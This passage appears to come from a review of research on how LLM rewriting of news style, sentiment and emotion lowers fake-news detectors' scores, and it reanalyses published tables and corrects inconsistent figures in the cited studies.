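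The three general-purpose models are now outdated, and their scores shouldn't be read as estimates for current systems. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) tested three somewhat newer models, LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, on sets A to D, again without training. On the hardest of the four sets, accuracy was significantly below 50% for every model on every dataset. On LUN, for example, LLaMA-3-8B fell from 87% to 37%. The models also remained confident. On LUN, their stated probability for the chosen answer stayed near 95% while they were mostly wrong, so a moderator who reviewed only the uncertain cases would have missed these errors.

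### Which half does the damage?

The crossed design makes it possible to see which rewriting matters more.

| Macro-F1 | Set A | Set B | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, PolitiFact | 76.17 | 74.95 | 78.28 | 77.05 |
| RoBERTa, LUN | 52.47 | 53.62 | 68.31 | 69.46 |
| LLaMA2-13B, PolitiFact | 33.24 | 34.48 | 53.64 | 55.45 |
| LLaMA2-13B, LUN | 32.64 | 33.00 | 50.81 | 51.33 |

Replacing CNN with *The New York Times* (A to B, or C to D) changes no detector's score by more than 4.5 points. Replacing the *National Enquirer* with *The Sun* (A to C, or B to D) raises RoBERTa's score on LUN by 16 points and LLaMA2-13B's by 18. Nearly all the other detectors also scored lower on the *Enquirer* sets, as did Singh and colleagues' models in the cases they examined set by set. With *The Sun* as the tabloid, the 38-point drop would have been 20 points.

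People usually cite the figure as evidence about disguised fake news. Wu and colleagues do so in their abstract, and Singh and colleagues repeat the claim. However, the gap between sets A and C comes entirely from real articles rewritten to sound like a tabloid, so some of the largest drops depend heavily on the less realistic half of the test.

Measuring how much disguise helps a fake article requires separate results for real and fake articles. Tahmasebi and colleagues published these for two detectors on PolitiFact. SheepDog detected 88% of the original fakes and between 78% and 85% of the disguised ones. Their own detector, AdSent, which rewrites every article in a neutral tone before classifying it, detected 84% of the original fakes and 91% to 93% of the disguised ones. AdSent's recall fell only on real articles, from 96% to 78% in *Enquirer* style and to 82% in *Sun* style. A lower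 total score on these sets therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a detector missed more fake news. AdSent is an unusual detector, though, so its results don't show that disguise generally fails.

Singh and colleagues found a similar imbalance in another set of rewrites, which GPT-3.5 made from the training articles. When all articles, real and fake, were rewritten to be "objective" or "neutral", the models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as before. When all were rewritten to be "sensational" or "emotionally triggering", accuracy fell to between 58% and 83% of its original value. The researchers suggest that the models treat alarmist language as a sign that an article is fake. They also say the rewrites may be so unusual that the models would do worse on any task. Ruling this out would require testing the same models on an unrelated task with the same rewrites, such as identifying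 each article's topic.

### Why LUN shows the largest falls

All ten trained detectors' scores fell more on LUN than on either of the other datasets. The fine-tuned language models' scores fell by between 21 and 32 points there, two or three times as much as on PolitiFact.

Wu and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that LUN's training and test articles come from different publishers, so what a classifier learns about style in training does not carry over to the test articles. This may not be true of their random split, and even if it is, it would lower the score on the original articles too, so it can't by itself explain a further drop after rewriting. The second, more convincing reason is that LUN's fake articles are satire, hoaxes and propaganda, each with a distinctive style, and rewriting reverses the link between such styles and the labels.

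LUN's labeling method largely explains why the detectors learned style so thoroughly. The label depends only on the publisher, so a detector that recognises news agency prose has learned something very close to the labeling rule. In PolitiFact, where fact-checkers judged the stories, relying on style would produce more mistakes during training.

GPT-3.5, InstructGPT and LLaMA2-13B were not trained on LUN's labels, so their results help show whether LUN's rewritten articles were simply harder to classify. If they were, all three models should have lost the most points on LUN. Only LLaMA2-13B lost more there than on PolitiFact. GPT-3.5 lost 20 points on LUN and 27 on PolitiFact, and InstructGPT lost 11 and 21. These results fit better with the explanation that training on LUN made detectors dependent on style.

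Verma's audit of the corpus whose real articles all come from Reuters supports the same conclusion. A simple word-based classifier reached an F1 score of 0.93 with only 543 labeled articles, which suggests that the publishers are easy to tell apart. A larger model, DistilBERT, did even better on ordinary test articles, but when the topics changed it lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of how well a model ranks fake articles above real ones), while the simple classifier lost 5.2. Similarly, on LUN, the purpose-built SAFE scored three points below RoBERTa on the original articles but 14 points above it on set A.

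So RoBERTa's original 82 on LUN is not a good measure of how well it recognises false stories. Neither is its 52 on set A, because the reversed styles hide whatever it learned from content.

### A publisher's name stands for many attributes

Asking GPT-3.5 to rewrite an article in the style of the *National Enquirer* doesn't specify which features to change. The model could make the tone more excited, shorten the sentences, choose simpler words, drop the names of sources or address the reader directly. It could also add a CNN dateline to a fake story, which would give the detector a false statement about the source. All of these changes would count as publisher style in the results.

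Even a narrower request changes several things at once. Wu and colleagues print an article about Malia Obama that GPT-3.5 rewrote in an "objective and professional" tone. The new version is calmer, but it is also less certain, less specific and longer. It adds "allegedly" to the claim that photos showed her smoking marijuana, changes "Just a month ago" to "Not long ago", and has a new closing paragraph.

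Several experiments suggest how much each element of a publisher's style could matter. In one, Wan and colleagues had Llama 3 change only an article's sentiment, its formality or the difficulty of its words. They arranged the training data so that the chosen property correlated with the label, then reversed the correlation in the test data. BERT's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 78% to 9% or less in all three cases. A detector can therefore learn a shortcut from word choice alone. Because the researchers put that shortcut into the training data themselves, the experiment doesn't show that detectors trained on ordinary news have learned it.

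Length and detail may matter as well. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) measured AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake article a higher "fake" score than a random real one (0.5 is chance). Their ordinary fine-tuned detector had an AUC of 0.94 on PolitiFact. The average was 0.855 when GPT-3.5 rewrote the test articles in publishers' styles, and 0.852 when the prompt asked only for a summary, with no mention of style. A summary changes more than length, but the similar result is a reason not to attribute all of the first drop to publisher style.

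*MANTIS* (2026) separates the bundle most carefully. Its rewriter, GPT-5-mini, received a long instruction to keep the main claims, names, numbers, dates and sources, to copy quotations word for word and to add nothing. It then changed one of three properties:

- *Writing style* was that of a mainstream newsroom or a popular tabloid. The prompt forbade the rewriter to name or imitate a particular outlet and told it to leave the emotion as it was.
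- *Emotion* was neutral or intensified.
- *Dissemination framing* presented the story either as useful public information or as something to attract attention and engagement.

In each test, fake articles got the more respectable version and real articles got the less respectable one. Two human annotators agreed that 58 of 60 sampled rewrites kept the factual claims. The table shows the drop in macro-F1 on PolitiFact (negative if the score rose), with the drops on set A for comparison.

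| Detector | Set A | Writing style | Emotion | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.68 | 5.21 | 1.10 | 2.40 |
| RoBERTa | 11.23 | 8.27 | −0.07 | 9.02 |
| DeBERTa | 11.73 | 3.70 | −1.22 | 8.29 |
| Qwen2.5-72B (untrained) | – | 20.41 | 12.99 | 26.15 |
| Llama-3.1-70B (untrained) | – | 18.48 | 12.66 | 18.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (untrained) | – | 19.49 | 22.01 | 23.65 |

The basic finding holds with a newer rewriter and much stricter instructions, but changing style alone affects the trained detectors less than naming a publisher to imitate. Changing the framing harms most of these detectors more than changing the style. Changes to style, emotion and framing also affect different articles. On GossipCop, Llama-3.1-8B misclassified 41 articles only after the style change, 42 only after the emotion change and 82 only after the framing change. Naming a publisher can change all three at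 once, so we can't tell from a score on sets A to D which of them a detector depends on.

Singh and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on PolitiFact, as did *MANTIS*. Its accuracy fell from 77% to an average of 43% on sets A to D, but only from 67% to 60% after the separate change of style. The two teams worded their question to the model differently, which probably explains the different starting accuracies. The difference between the two drops is still large enough to suggest that the publisher prompt changes a great deal besides writing style.

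### Other rewriters and newer detectors

Park and colleagues used the same publisher prompt as Wu and colleagues but rewrote the whole test set, real and fake, in the style of one publisher at a time. As in a neutralised set, both classes then share one style, which should make the test milder. Park and colleagues also used more PolitiFact articles, 774 in total.

| AUC on PolitiFact | Original | CNN | *New York Times* | *The Sun* | *National Enquirer* |
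|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.936 | 0.813 | 0.869 | 0.879 | 0.859 |
| GPT-3.5 (untrained) | 0.704 | 0.582 | 0.624 | 0.617 | 0.527 |
| GPT-4 (untrained) | 0.782 | 0.713 | 0.675 | 0.703 | 0.602 |

Every style lowered every score, but no score fell below chance, as one would expect if the detectors had lost a cue but weren't being misled by it. CNN's style hurt the fine-tuned detector most, while the *Enquirer*'s hurt the two general-purpose models most, so no one publisher's style was hardest for every detector. The fine-tuned detector's average was 0.831 with Gemini-Pro as the rewriter and 0.855 with GPT-3.5, so the effect is not specific to one rewriter.

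SheepDog's scores on PolitiFact sets A to D (80.99, 79.89, 82.36 and 81.24) are identical in Wu and colleagues' paper and Tahmasebi and colleagues' paper, and *MANTIS* takes them from the latter. The three reports of these scores should therefore count as one result.

Evidence about the newest models is more limited. The score of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, fell 19 points on PolitiFact after the change of style, but that test has only 90 articles. On GossipCop, which has 1,584 articles, its score fell 3 points, but the original score was only 53, which left little room for a larger drop.

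*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) tested four models that were at the frontier in early 2026. DeepSeek-V3.2 rewrote 50 real celebrity stories from GossipCop in the hard-news style used for politics or crime. If the stories' gossipy style made the models more likely to answer "fake", the rewritten versions should have received that answer less often.

| Detector | Called fake before | Called fake after |
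|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11 of 50 | 16 of 50 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 50 | 1 of 50 |

None of the models labelled more stories "real" after the rewriting. GPT-5.2 even seems to have become more likely to answer "fake", with seven stories changing from "real" to "fake" and two changing the other way. But a split at least that uneven would occur about 18% of the time by chance. DeepSeek-V3.2's total stayed the same because three stories changed in each direction, and these changes may not be due to style either. When Lai reran this model on the unaltered text of 249 real stories that it had earlier labelled "fake", it changed its answer on 38%.

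The rewriting changed more than style. The average story shrank from 231 words to 139, and only about half of the named people, places and organisations remained. A calmer style may have made a story more believable, while the missing details may have made it less so.

The low numbers for Claude and Gemini also don't show that these models are unaffected by style. All 50 stories were real, so a model that labeled every story real would have had a perfect score, and Lai measured performance on fake stories only for DeepSeek-V3.2, which detected about half of them. The stories are years old, so a recent model may be relying on training data about whether a couple really did divorce.

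## Experiments that change or remove an article's sentiment

A publisher's style combines many properties, including sentiment. A test designer can change sentiment without naming any outlet, which should make the result easier to interpret. Tahmasebi and colleagues had a language model rewrite the PolitiFact and GossipCop test articles in positive, negative and neutral tones. They first guessed which tones would mislead detectors, but found that a tone they had not guessed could be more misleading.

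### Does fake news lean negative?

The guess came from *On Sentiment of Online Fake News* (2020), in which Nokhbeh Zaeem, Li and Barber ran three sentiment-analysis programs on collections of labeled news with about 95,000 items in total. Negative items were false more often than positive ones. The researchers measured this link with a statistic called gamma. Among all pairs of items that differ in both truth and sentiment, gamma is the share in which the true item is more positive minus the share in which the false item is. Zero means no link, and 1 means the true item is more positive in every such pair. Gamma was between 0.04 and 0.48 in ten combinations of collection and program, and practically zero in the other two.

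The highest value came from PolitiFact with AFINN, a program that adds up scores for emotive words. This is the share of true items for each sentiment, according to AFINN:

| Sentiment | PolitiFact | GossipCop | Source collection of LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 31% | 72% | 16% |
| Neutral | 72% | 74% | 17% |
| Positive | 63% | 82% | 26% |

Neutral items were true most often on PolitiFact, and positive items were true most often on the other two collections. The tone that goes with real news therefore depends on the dataset, and the link is weak on GossipCop. Gamma can't show the PolitiFact pattern, because it only measures whether truth tends to rise as sentiment becomes more positive. On PolitiFact, 56% of items had a score of exactly zero, compared with 6% in LUN's source collection, so the PolitiFact figures may describe headlines more than articles.

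*Fake News Theories* (2026), a review of ideas from the social sciences, lists two easily confused predictions. Fake news should contain more emotive language than real news and, in particular, more negative emotion. The first prediction concerns the strength of the emotion and the second its direction. Tahmasebi and colleagues based their reversed set only on direction.

### Negative real articles and positive fake ones

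The rewriting prompt contained a target sentiment and the instruction "but do not change any facts!" In the reversed set, real articles were rewritten to be negative and fake articles to be positive. The table gives macro-F1 before and after rewriting.

| Detector | PolitiFact | Drop | GossipCop | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 81.33 → 59.82 | 21.51 | 74.05 → 57.96 | 16.09 |
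| SheepDog (trained on restyled articles) | 89.92 → 78.44 | 11.48 | 77.08 → 70.64 | 6.44 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B (untrained) | 72.66 → 67.74 | 4.92 | 54.38 → 50.41 | 3.97 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (untrained) | 58.40 → 53.25 | 5.15 | 46.82 → 41.35 | 5.47 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that the trained detectors are less robust because their scores fell further. But the untrained models started with lower scores, so they had less room to fall. Random guessing would score about 50 on these balanced sets, and Qwen was already below that on the original GossipCop articles. SheepDog's score fell further than either untrained model's on both datasets, but it was still the best on both reversed sets.

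RoBERTa's drop on PolitiFact is the largest in the table, but its original score is six points lower than the 87.40 Wu and colleagues reported for RoBERTa on the same 90 articles. On GossipCop, the two teams' original scores match to two decimal places, which suggests that one team copied the other's score instead of measuring it again.

### Following each prediction

Tahmasebi and colleagues recorded three letters for every article, because a drop in a detector's overall score doesn't show which articles it got wrong. Each letter is R for real or F for fake. The first is the correct label, the second is the detector's label for the original, and the third, written after an arrow, is its label for the rewritten version. For example, RR→F is a real article that the detector labeled correctly at first and called fake after the rewriting. FF→R is a fake article that it caught at first and then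 missed.

They published these counts for LLaMA-3.1-8B only:

| Change | PolitiFact, positive | PolitiFact, negative | PolitiFact, neutral | GossipCop, positive | GossipCop, negative | GossipCop, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR→R | 32 | 32 | 40 | 373 | 334 | 552 |
| RR→F | 12 | 13 | 5 | 260 | 299 | 81 |
| RF→R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 | 27 | 78 |
| RF→F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 141 | 132 | 81 |
| FR→R | 16 | 13 | 19 | 328 | 253 | 463 |
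| FR→F | 7 | 10 | 4 | 197 | 272 | 62 |
| FF→R | 4 | 2 | 10 | 26 | 34 | 128 |
| FF→F | 18 | 20 | 12 | 241 | 233 | 139 |

(The first column of counts adds up to 89 articles, not 90. With 33 instead of 32 at the top, it reproduces the published macro-F1 exactly, so the calculations below use 33.)

On the original PolitiFact articles, the model correctly classified all 45 real articles and 22 of the 45 fakes. After neutralisation, it classified five real articles as fake. It missed ten fakes it had previously detected and detected four it had previously missed, so the number of fakes detected fell to 16. The macro-F1 was 59.33 for the neutral versions, compared with 64.16 for the positive versions and 68.87 for the negative ones. The model therefore performed worst on neutral text, which the initial hypothesis had not singled out.

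Results for the neutral and emotional versions differ mainly on the fake articles. The model classified 29 neutral fakes as real, compared with 20 positive and 15 negative ones. It did better on neutral real articles than on emotional ones, but not by enough to offset the extra errors on fakes. GossipCop shows the same pattern with larger counts, with 591 neutral fakes classified as real, compared with 354 positive and 287 negative ones.

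From this, Tahmasebi and colleagues infer a bias towards reading neutral articles as real and emotional ones as fake. The second half of that claim has much better support than the first. This is how often the model answered "real":

| Version | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68 of 90 | 1,158 of 1,584 |
| Neutral | 69 of 90 | 1,221 of 1,584 |
| Positive | 53 of 90 | 745 of 1,584 |
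| Negative | 47 of 90 | 648 of 1,584 |

The model was heavily biased towards labelling the original articles "real", and neutralising their sentiment hardly changed that. Adding positive or negative emotion made it label articles "fake" much more often. On PolitiFact, neutralisation hurt performance because the model became worse at distinguishing real articles from fake ones, not because it became more biased towards "real".

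How much harder neutral text was also depends on the metric. On GossipCop, the model labeled 831 neutral articles and 829 positive ones correctly, so its accuracy was almost the same on both sets. Its macro-F1 was almost four points lower on the neutral set because macro-F1 penalizes favoring one label.

### Nine test sets from one table

The model classified each article separately, so anyone can combine the real articles from one version with the fake articles from another and score the resulting test set. Three tones for each class give nine test sets. Each cell below gives macro-F1 on PolitiFact, then GossipCop. The scores on the original articles were 72.7 and 54.4.

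| | Fakes positive | Fakes negative | Fakes neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real articles positive | 64.2 / 52.3 | 70.0 / 56.3 | 52.8 / 36.5 |
| Real articles negative | 63.1 / 50.3 | 68.9 / 54.3 | 51.8 / 34.8 |
| Real articles neutral | 71.4 / 66.9 | 77.5 / 71.5 | 59.3 / 48.7 |

Tahmasebi and colleagues' reversed set pairs negative real articles with positive fakes. Their guess was partly right, since the opposite pairing (positive real articles, negative fakes) gives higher scores on both datasets. But it missed the most damaging combination, negative real articles with neutral fakes, which lowers the score by about 20 points on either dataset. The reversed set lowers it by 10 points on PolitiFact and 4 on GossipCop.

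The most favourable set combines neutral real articles with negative fake ones. On GossipCop, the model scores 71.5 on this set, more than twice its score on the worst set, although both contain the same stories and labels. A designer who guessed that fake news is neutral and real news negative, and reversed the two to test the detector, would have produced something close to this set, seen scores rise, and might have concluded that the detector was robust.

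A designer's guess about which direction is harmful therefore has to be tested. This takes little work, because the designer only has to rewrite each article once in every tone and then score all the combinations. It is best to choose the direction on a separate set of articles before using the test set, since the worst of nine scores will be low partly by chance. The choice also has to be based on results from more than one detector. Tahmasebi and colleagues adopted neutral text as their standard attack after examining only LLaMA, which they described as the best and most robust model in the reversed test. LLaMA had the smallest drops, but SheepDog had higher scores.

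### Numbers that don't add up

Calculated from the grid, LLaMA's score on the reversed PolitiFact set should be about 63.1, but the paper reports 67.74. If 63.1 is right, the drop is 9.6 points, almost double the 4.9 that Tahmasebi and colleagues give. Random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the difference, because they ran the model once, with a setting that always picks the most probable answer. The same calculation for GossipCop gives 50.3, very close to the published 50.41, so the method of combining the columns seems to be right. The published 4.9-point drop is part of the evidence that untrained models are more robust, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it.

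A second problem is in the results for DeBERTa on neutralised PolitiFact. The paper reports 100% precision for both classes, but recalls of 76.92% for real articles and 40.01% for fake ones. This combination is impossible, because if every "real" and "fake" answer is correct, the detector has made no mistakes and both recalls must also be 100%.

The row is consistent if DeBERTa recognised all 45 real articles and caught 18 of the 45 fakes. Those counts give an accuracy of 70.00% and a macro-F1 of 67.03, both as published. Precision for real articles would then be 62.5%, and the 76.92 would be their F1 score, printed in the wrong column. The row's overall scores are therefore probably correct.

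### Do detectors read neutral text as real?

Tahmasebi and colleagues claim that current detectors in general are biased towards "real". Their results on neutralised articles provide a test of this claim. The DeBERTa figures for PolitiFact include the correction above.

| Detector | Dataset | Real articles recognised | Fakes caught | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | PolitiFact | 100% | 40% | 67.03 |
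| DeBERTa | GossipCop | 55.30% | 86.86% | 70.35 |
| SheepDog | PolitiFact | 68.88% | 97.77% | 82.98 |
| SheepDog | GossipCop | 7.26% | 96.46% | 39.63 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | PolitiFact | 88.88% | 35.55% | 59.33 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | GossipCop | 79.54% | 25.37% | 48.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PolitiFact | 95.55% | 22.22% | 52.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GossipCop | 99.11% | 3.66% | 37.05 |

The two untrained models fit the claim. The most extreme result is Qwen's on GossipCop, where it caught only 29 of 792 fakes. Even there, neutral tone may not be the main cause. When *MANTIS* tested the same model on GossipCop's original articles, the model scored 54.4% accuracy and 43.6 macro-F1. On a balanced set, it could get both scores only by giving about 94% of the articles the same label, almost certainly "real".

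SheepDog erred in the opposite direction, labeling more articles fake after neutralisation in all three tests. It labeled nearly every neutralised GossipCop article fake and correctly identified only 7.26% of the real ones. On PolitiFact, neutralisation lowered the share of real articles it correctly identified from 91% to 69% and raised the share of fakes it caught from 88% to 98%. The same study tested a PolitiFact-trained SheepDog detector on the LUN articles, where neutralisation lowered the share of real articles it correctly identified from 57% to 45% and left the share of fakes it caught at 77%.

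DeBERTa's results moved in opposite directions on PolitiFact and GossipCop. A plausible reason is that, in the training data, neutral items were most often true on PolitiFact, while positive items were most often true on GossipCop. GossipCop's real articles also share the house style of E! Online, so a rewriter that flattens their prose may remove what a trained detector had learned to associate with "real". This doesn't explain SheepDog's behaviour on PolitiFact.

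The claim therefore applies only to two untrained models of modest size. SheepDog's errors behind its 39.63 on GossipCop were almost entirely real articles classified as fake, so that score is not evidence that detectors miss neutral fake articles.

These figures also bear on the choice between reversal and neutralisation. In theory, reversal is the harsher test if the designer guesses right. In practice, neutralisation gave the lower score in five of the six cases where Tahmasebi and colleagues report both. The exception is SheepDog on PolitiFact, with 78.44 on the reversed set and 82.98 on the neutralised one. No such comparison is possible for an ordinary fine-tuned model, because they tested RoBERTa on the reversed articles and DeBERTa on the neutralised ones. (Their own detector, AdSent, scored 87.76 on neutralised PolitiFact.)

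### Changing the strength of the emotion

The most damaging pairing in the grid resembles the emotion test in *MANTIS*, where fake articles are neutral and real ones more emotional. The added emotion has to suit the event, so a real article about a disaster becomes sadder or angrier, and one about a recovery becomes more hopeful.

LLaMA-3.1-8B lost 15 points of macro-F1 on PolitiFact and 6 on GossipCop. Both drops are smaller than the drop of about 20 points in the grid for negative real articles and neutral fakes. Six other untrained models lost between 7 and 22 points on PolitiFact and between 2 and 7 on GossipCop, where all six had started near 50 or below.

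The clearest result comes from the 1,350 posts that *MANTIS* used from Weibo21, a collection of Chinese social media posts on nine topics. Four untrained models had macro-F1 scores of 63 to 77 on the original posts, high enough for a drop to show, and scored 15 to 25 points lower on the altered versions. LLaMA-3.1-8B's accuracy fell to 43%, worse than guessing, so tone probably pushed it towards the wrong answer.

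The fine-tuned detectors' scores hardly changed. On GossipCop, BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa lost between 1 and 2.2 points, whereas RoBERTa lost 16 on Tahmasebi and colleagues' reversed set. The gap has at least two possible explanations. A detector trained on these datasets may have learned to tell positive articles from negative ones but not calm articles from emotional ones. Or some of the drop on the reversed set may come from forcing a tone that doesn't suit the story. Making a wedding report negative takes more than changing the adjectives, whereas *MANTIS* let good news stay good. Running RoBERTa on positive and negative versions made under the *MANTIS* instructions would help to separate these explanations.

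SheepDog scored 76.25 on GossipCop before the *MANTIS* emotion test and 76.19 after it. This may not contradict the 39.63 above, because *MANTIS* neutralised only the fake articles, and SheepDog's failures in the other study were on neutral real ones.

### Joy, anger, sadness and happiness

An experiment can also give real and fake articles the same emotion. Guo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM-Generated Explanations for Detecting Emotionally Rewritten Fake News*, had GPT-4o rewrite every test article, real or fake, once for each of four emotions. As with neutralisation, this requires no guess about which way to shift each class's sentiment. The one-line prompt didn't include an instruction to keep the facts. The table gives SheepDog's accuracy, averaged over ten training runs.

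| Dataset | Original | Joy | Happiness | Sadness | Anger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact | 88.77 | 76.11 | 71.67 | 79.89 | 84.22 |
| GossipCop | 75.89 | 75.11 | 74.66 | 76.03 | 75.95 |
| LUN | 92.61 | 85.90 | 87.41 | 86.71 | 88.43 |

On PolitiFact, cheerful versions lowered scores the most and angry versions the least. Political news is seldom joyful (AFINN rated only 153 of 1,056 PolitiFact items positive), so the cheerful versions are probably the least like anything in the training data. Joy and happiness mean almost the same thing, yet their PolitiFact scores differ by 4.4 points, which is four articles out of 90. A gap of that size between two tones on PolitiFact could therefore come entirely from how one batch of rewrites turned out. On the two larger datasets, the scores for joy and happiness are within 1.5 points of each other.

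Scores on GossipCop barely changed. Guo and colleagues suggest that celebrity news is already emotional, so adding emotion changes it less. That would also fit the finding that SheepDog's performance collapsed on neutralised GossipCop articles, because removing emotion changes such articles much more. The study's other baselines, ENDEF and ARG, also received background text that GPT-4o had written from the original article, so their scores are a weaker measure of the effect of tone.

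### Conspiracy tweets in a friendlier tone

*ConspEmoLLM-v2* (Liu, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to tweets that promote conspiracy theories about COVID-19. GPT-4o wrote a neutral and a positive version of each tweet. The detectors then sorted tweets into those that promote a conspiracy theory, those that only mention one and unrelated tweets. The table shows the percentage of conspiracy tweets that each detector caught.

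| Detector | Original | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConspEmoLLM (fine-tuned) | 61.9 | 12.8 | 7.2 |
| ConspLLM (fine-tuned) | 57.5 | 10.6 | 8.3 |
| Mistral-7B (untrained) | 71.9 | 34.4 | 12.2 |
| Llama 3.2-3B (untrained) | 98.3 | 68.6 | 33.3 |
| ChatGPT (untrained) | 94.7 | 62.5 | 32.8 |

Positive text, rather than neutral text, was the hardest to classify here. With LLaMA-3.1-8B on news articles, a positive tone had made fake ones easier to detect, so even the ranking of tones by difficulty doesn't carry over from one kind of text to another.

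ConspEmoLLM and ConspLLM did equally badly, though only ConspEmoLLM builds on a model trained to analyse emotions. Liu and colleagues had expected that training to make it vulnerable, but the weakness more likely comes from the tweets, which were the same for both models.

The size of these falls should be interpreted with some caution. In the one example that Liu and colleagues print in full, the original tweet calls the director of the World Health Organization guilty of killing his own people. The neutral version says that there are allegations against him, which is a weaker claim as well as a calmer one. A friendlier tone can also change the right answer, because the task is to recognise tweets that promote a conspiracy theory. GPT-4o classified fewer than half of the positive versions as still conveying the conspiracy theory. The team discarded the rest, so the scores for positive text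 come from 174 tweets, compared with 360 originals. Liu and colleagues also rewrote no harmless tweets, so their results can't show whether the detectors could still distinguish conspiracy tweets from harmless ones.

### Sentiment without rewriting

Wan and colleagues selected existing texts instead of rewriting them, so rewriting could not introduce unintended changes. They chose the texts so that the link between sentiment and label in training was reversed in testing. They then compared a DeBERTa detector trained on this skewed selection with one trained on a random selection of the same size.

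On Pheme, a collection of Twitter rumours, accuracy was 90% after random training and 31% after the skewed training. Unaltered sentiment can therefore become a strong shortcut. On PolitiFact, however, accuracy fell only from 90% to 85%, and on GossipCop it rose from 48% to 57%. These percentages are consistent with test sets of about 20 articles, where one article changes accuracy by five points, so they neither confirm nor contradict the large drops that Tahmasebi and colleagues found on the same two datasets.

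## Telling the effect of the attribute from the effect of machine rewriting

Wan and colleagues selected existing texts, which left every article as its author wrote it. In the rewriting studies, the originals in PolitiFact, GossipCop and LUN predate chatbots, but a language model produced the altered versions. The two versions therefore differ in who or what wrote them as well as in the chosen attribute. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored 72.7 on the original PolitiFact articles and 59.3 on the neutralised ones. That 13-point drop could come from the missing emotion, from other traits the model introduced in rewriting, or from both.

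In an altered test set, both the real and the fake articles are machine-written, so a detector can't use machine authorship to tell them apart. But the rewriting can still lower the detector's score in two ways. If the detector has learned that machine-written text tends to be fake, it will label too many rewritten articles "fake", including real ones. Even if it hasn't, the rewriter may remove cues that the detector uses, such as exclamation marks or a publisher's habits.

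### When training makes machine-written text look fake

The best-known evidence of the first kind of error comes from Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*. They gave ChatGPT the titles and descriptions of human-written fake articles and asked it to fabricate a matching story for each. This produced 97 new fakes for PolitiFact and 4,084 for GossipCop. They combined these with equal numbers of human-written fakes and with human-written real articles to make two datasets, PolitiFact++ and GossipCop++. They then trained and tested five families of language model, each in a base and a large version.

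Half of the test articles were real, a quarter were human-written fakes and a quarter were machine-written fakes. (The paper lists 4,169 real articles for GossipCop++, but its overall accuracies are consistent with about twice that many.) None of the real articles were machine-written, so a detector could classify every machine-written article correctly just by recognizing machine writing. A rule that called all machine-written text fake and all human-written text real would be 75% accurate without considering any claims. Seven of the ten detectors scored below 75% on PolitiFact++. On GossipCop++, the best detector reached 88%.

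The detectors caught 98% to 100% of the machine-written fakes in both GossipCop++ and PolitiFact++, but only 56% to 78% of the human-written fakes in GossipCop++ and 30% to 68% of those in PolitiFact++.

This gap alone doesn't prove that the detectors were biased against machine-written text, because ChatGPT's fabrications might have been easier to recognise as false. To check, Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles. If the detectors were responding to falsehood, they should still have labelled these articles "real", but most of the time they didn't. The table gives the percentage of GossipCop++ articles that each large model labelled correctly. The arrows show the effect of adding paraphrased real articles to the training data as a remedy.

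| Detector | Human-written real | Machine-written fake | Human-written fake | Paraphrased real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 80.9 | 99.9 | 78.0 → 84.5 | 24.2 → 90.7 |
| BERT | 87.4 | 99.4 | 70.1 → 77.9 | 52.6 → 89.5 |
| ELECTRA | 80.2 | 99.9 | 71.7 → 77.6 | 32.0 → 90.8 |
| ALBERT | 93.0 | 98.5 | 56.4 → 62.4 | 58.0 → 93.5 |
| DeBERTa | 92.6 | 99.9 | 67.6 → 77.4 | 38.4 → 94.1 |

Before the remedy, paraphrasing a real GossipCop++ article lowered a detector's chance of recognising it as real by 35 to 57 percentage points, although nobody had asked ChatGPT to change the article's tone or style. Two members of the team rated the paraphrases about as readable and authentic as the originals, so a rewrite that looks harmless to a person can still mislead a detector. The PolitiFact++ results also suggest that paraphrasing lowers recognition, but less clearly. RoBERTa-large, for example, recognised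 only 30% of the human-written real articles to begin with, and 26% of the paraphrases.

The effect of new training examples also helps to identify the cause. They raised RoBERTa's score on the paraphrases from 24% to 91%, which should not have happened if the paraphrases had simply been garbled. Detectors also got better at identifying human-written fakes in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and dataset. A shift in the balance of the training data can't explain this improvement, because extra real articles should make a detector less likely to answer "fake".

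However, the remedy may have introduced a new shortcut. ChatGPT wrote the fakes from a title and a description, but it wrote the real articles by paraphrasing complete human texts. A detector could learn to distinguish fabrications from paraphrases, and would then label a paraphrased human-written fake as real. The fake half of an altered test set consists of such paraphrased fakes, but neither dataset contains any.

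In a second analysis, Su and colleagues measured features such as punctuation, pronouns and word length, and found that machine-written fakes differed more from human-written real articles than human-written fakes did. They also trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, using only features that did not separate the two kinds of fake in GossipCop++. It caught fewer machine-written fakes (87% instead of 96%) and more human-written ones (54% instead of 47%). Overall accuracy fell from 74% to 71%, so removing the features that distinguished machine-written from human-written fakes also removed some information useful for telling real articles from fake ones.

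These results don't apply directly to the ordinary detectors in the style and sentiment experiments. Those detectors were trained on old news articles, with no machine-written fakes, so they could not have learned to treat machine-written text as fake. Rewriting alone could still affect them, and several paraphrasing studies provide evidence on this.

### Paraphrasing with no particular attribute in mind

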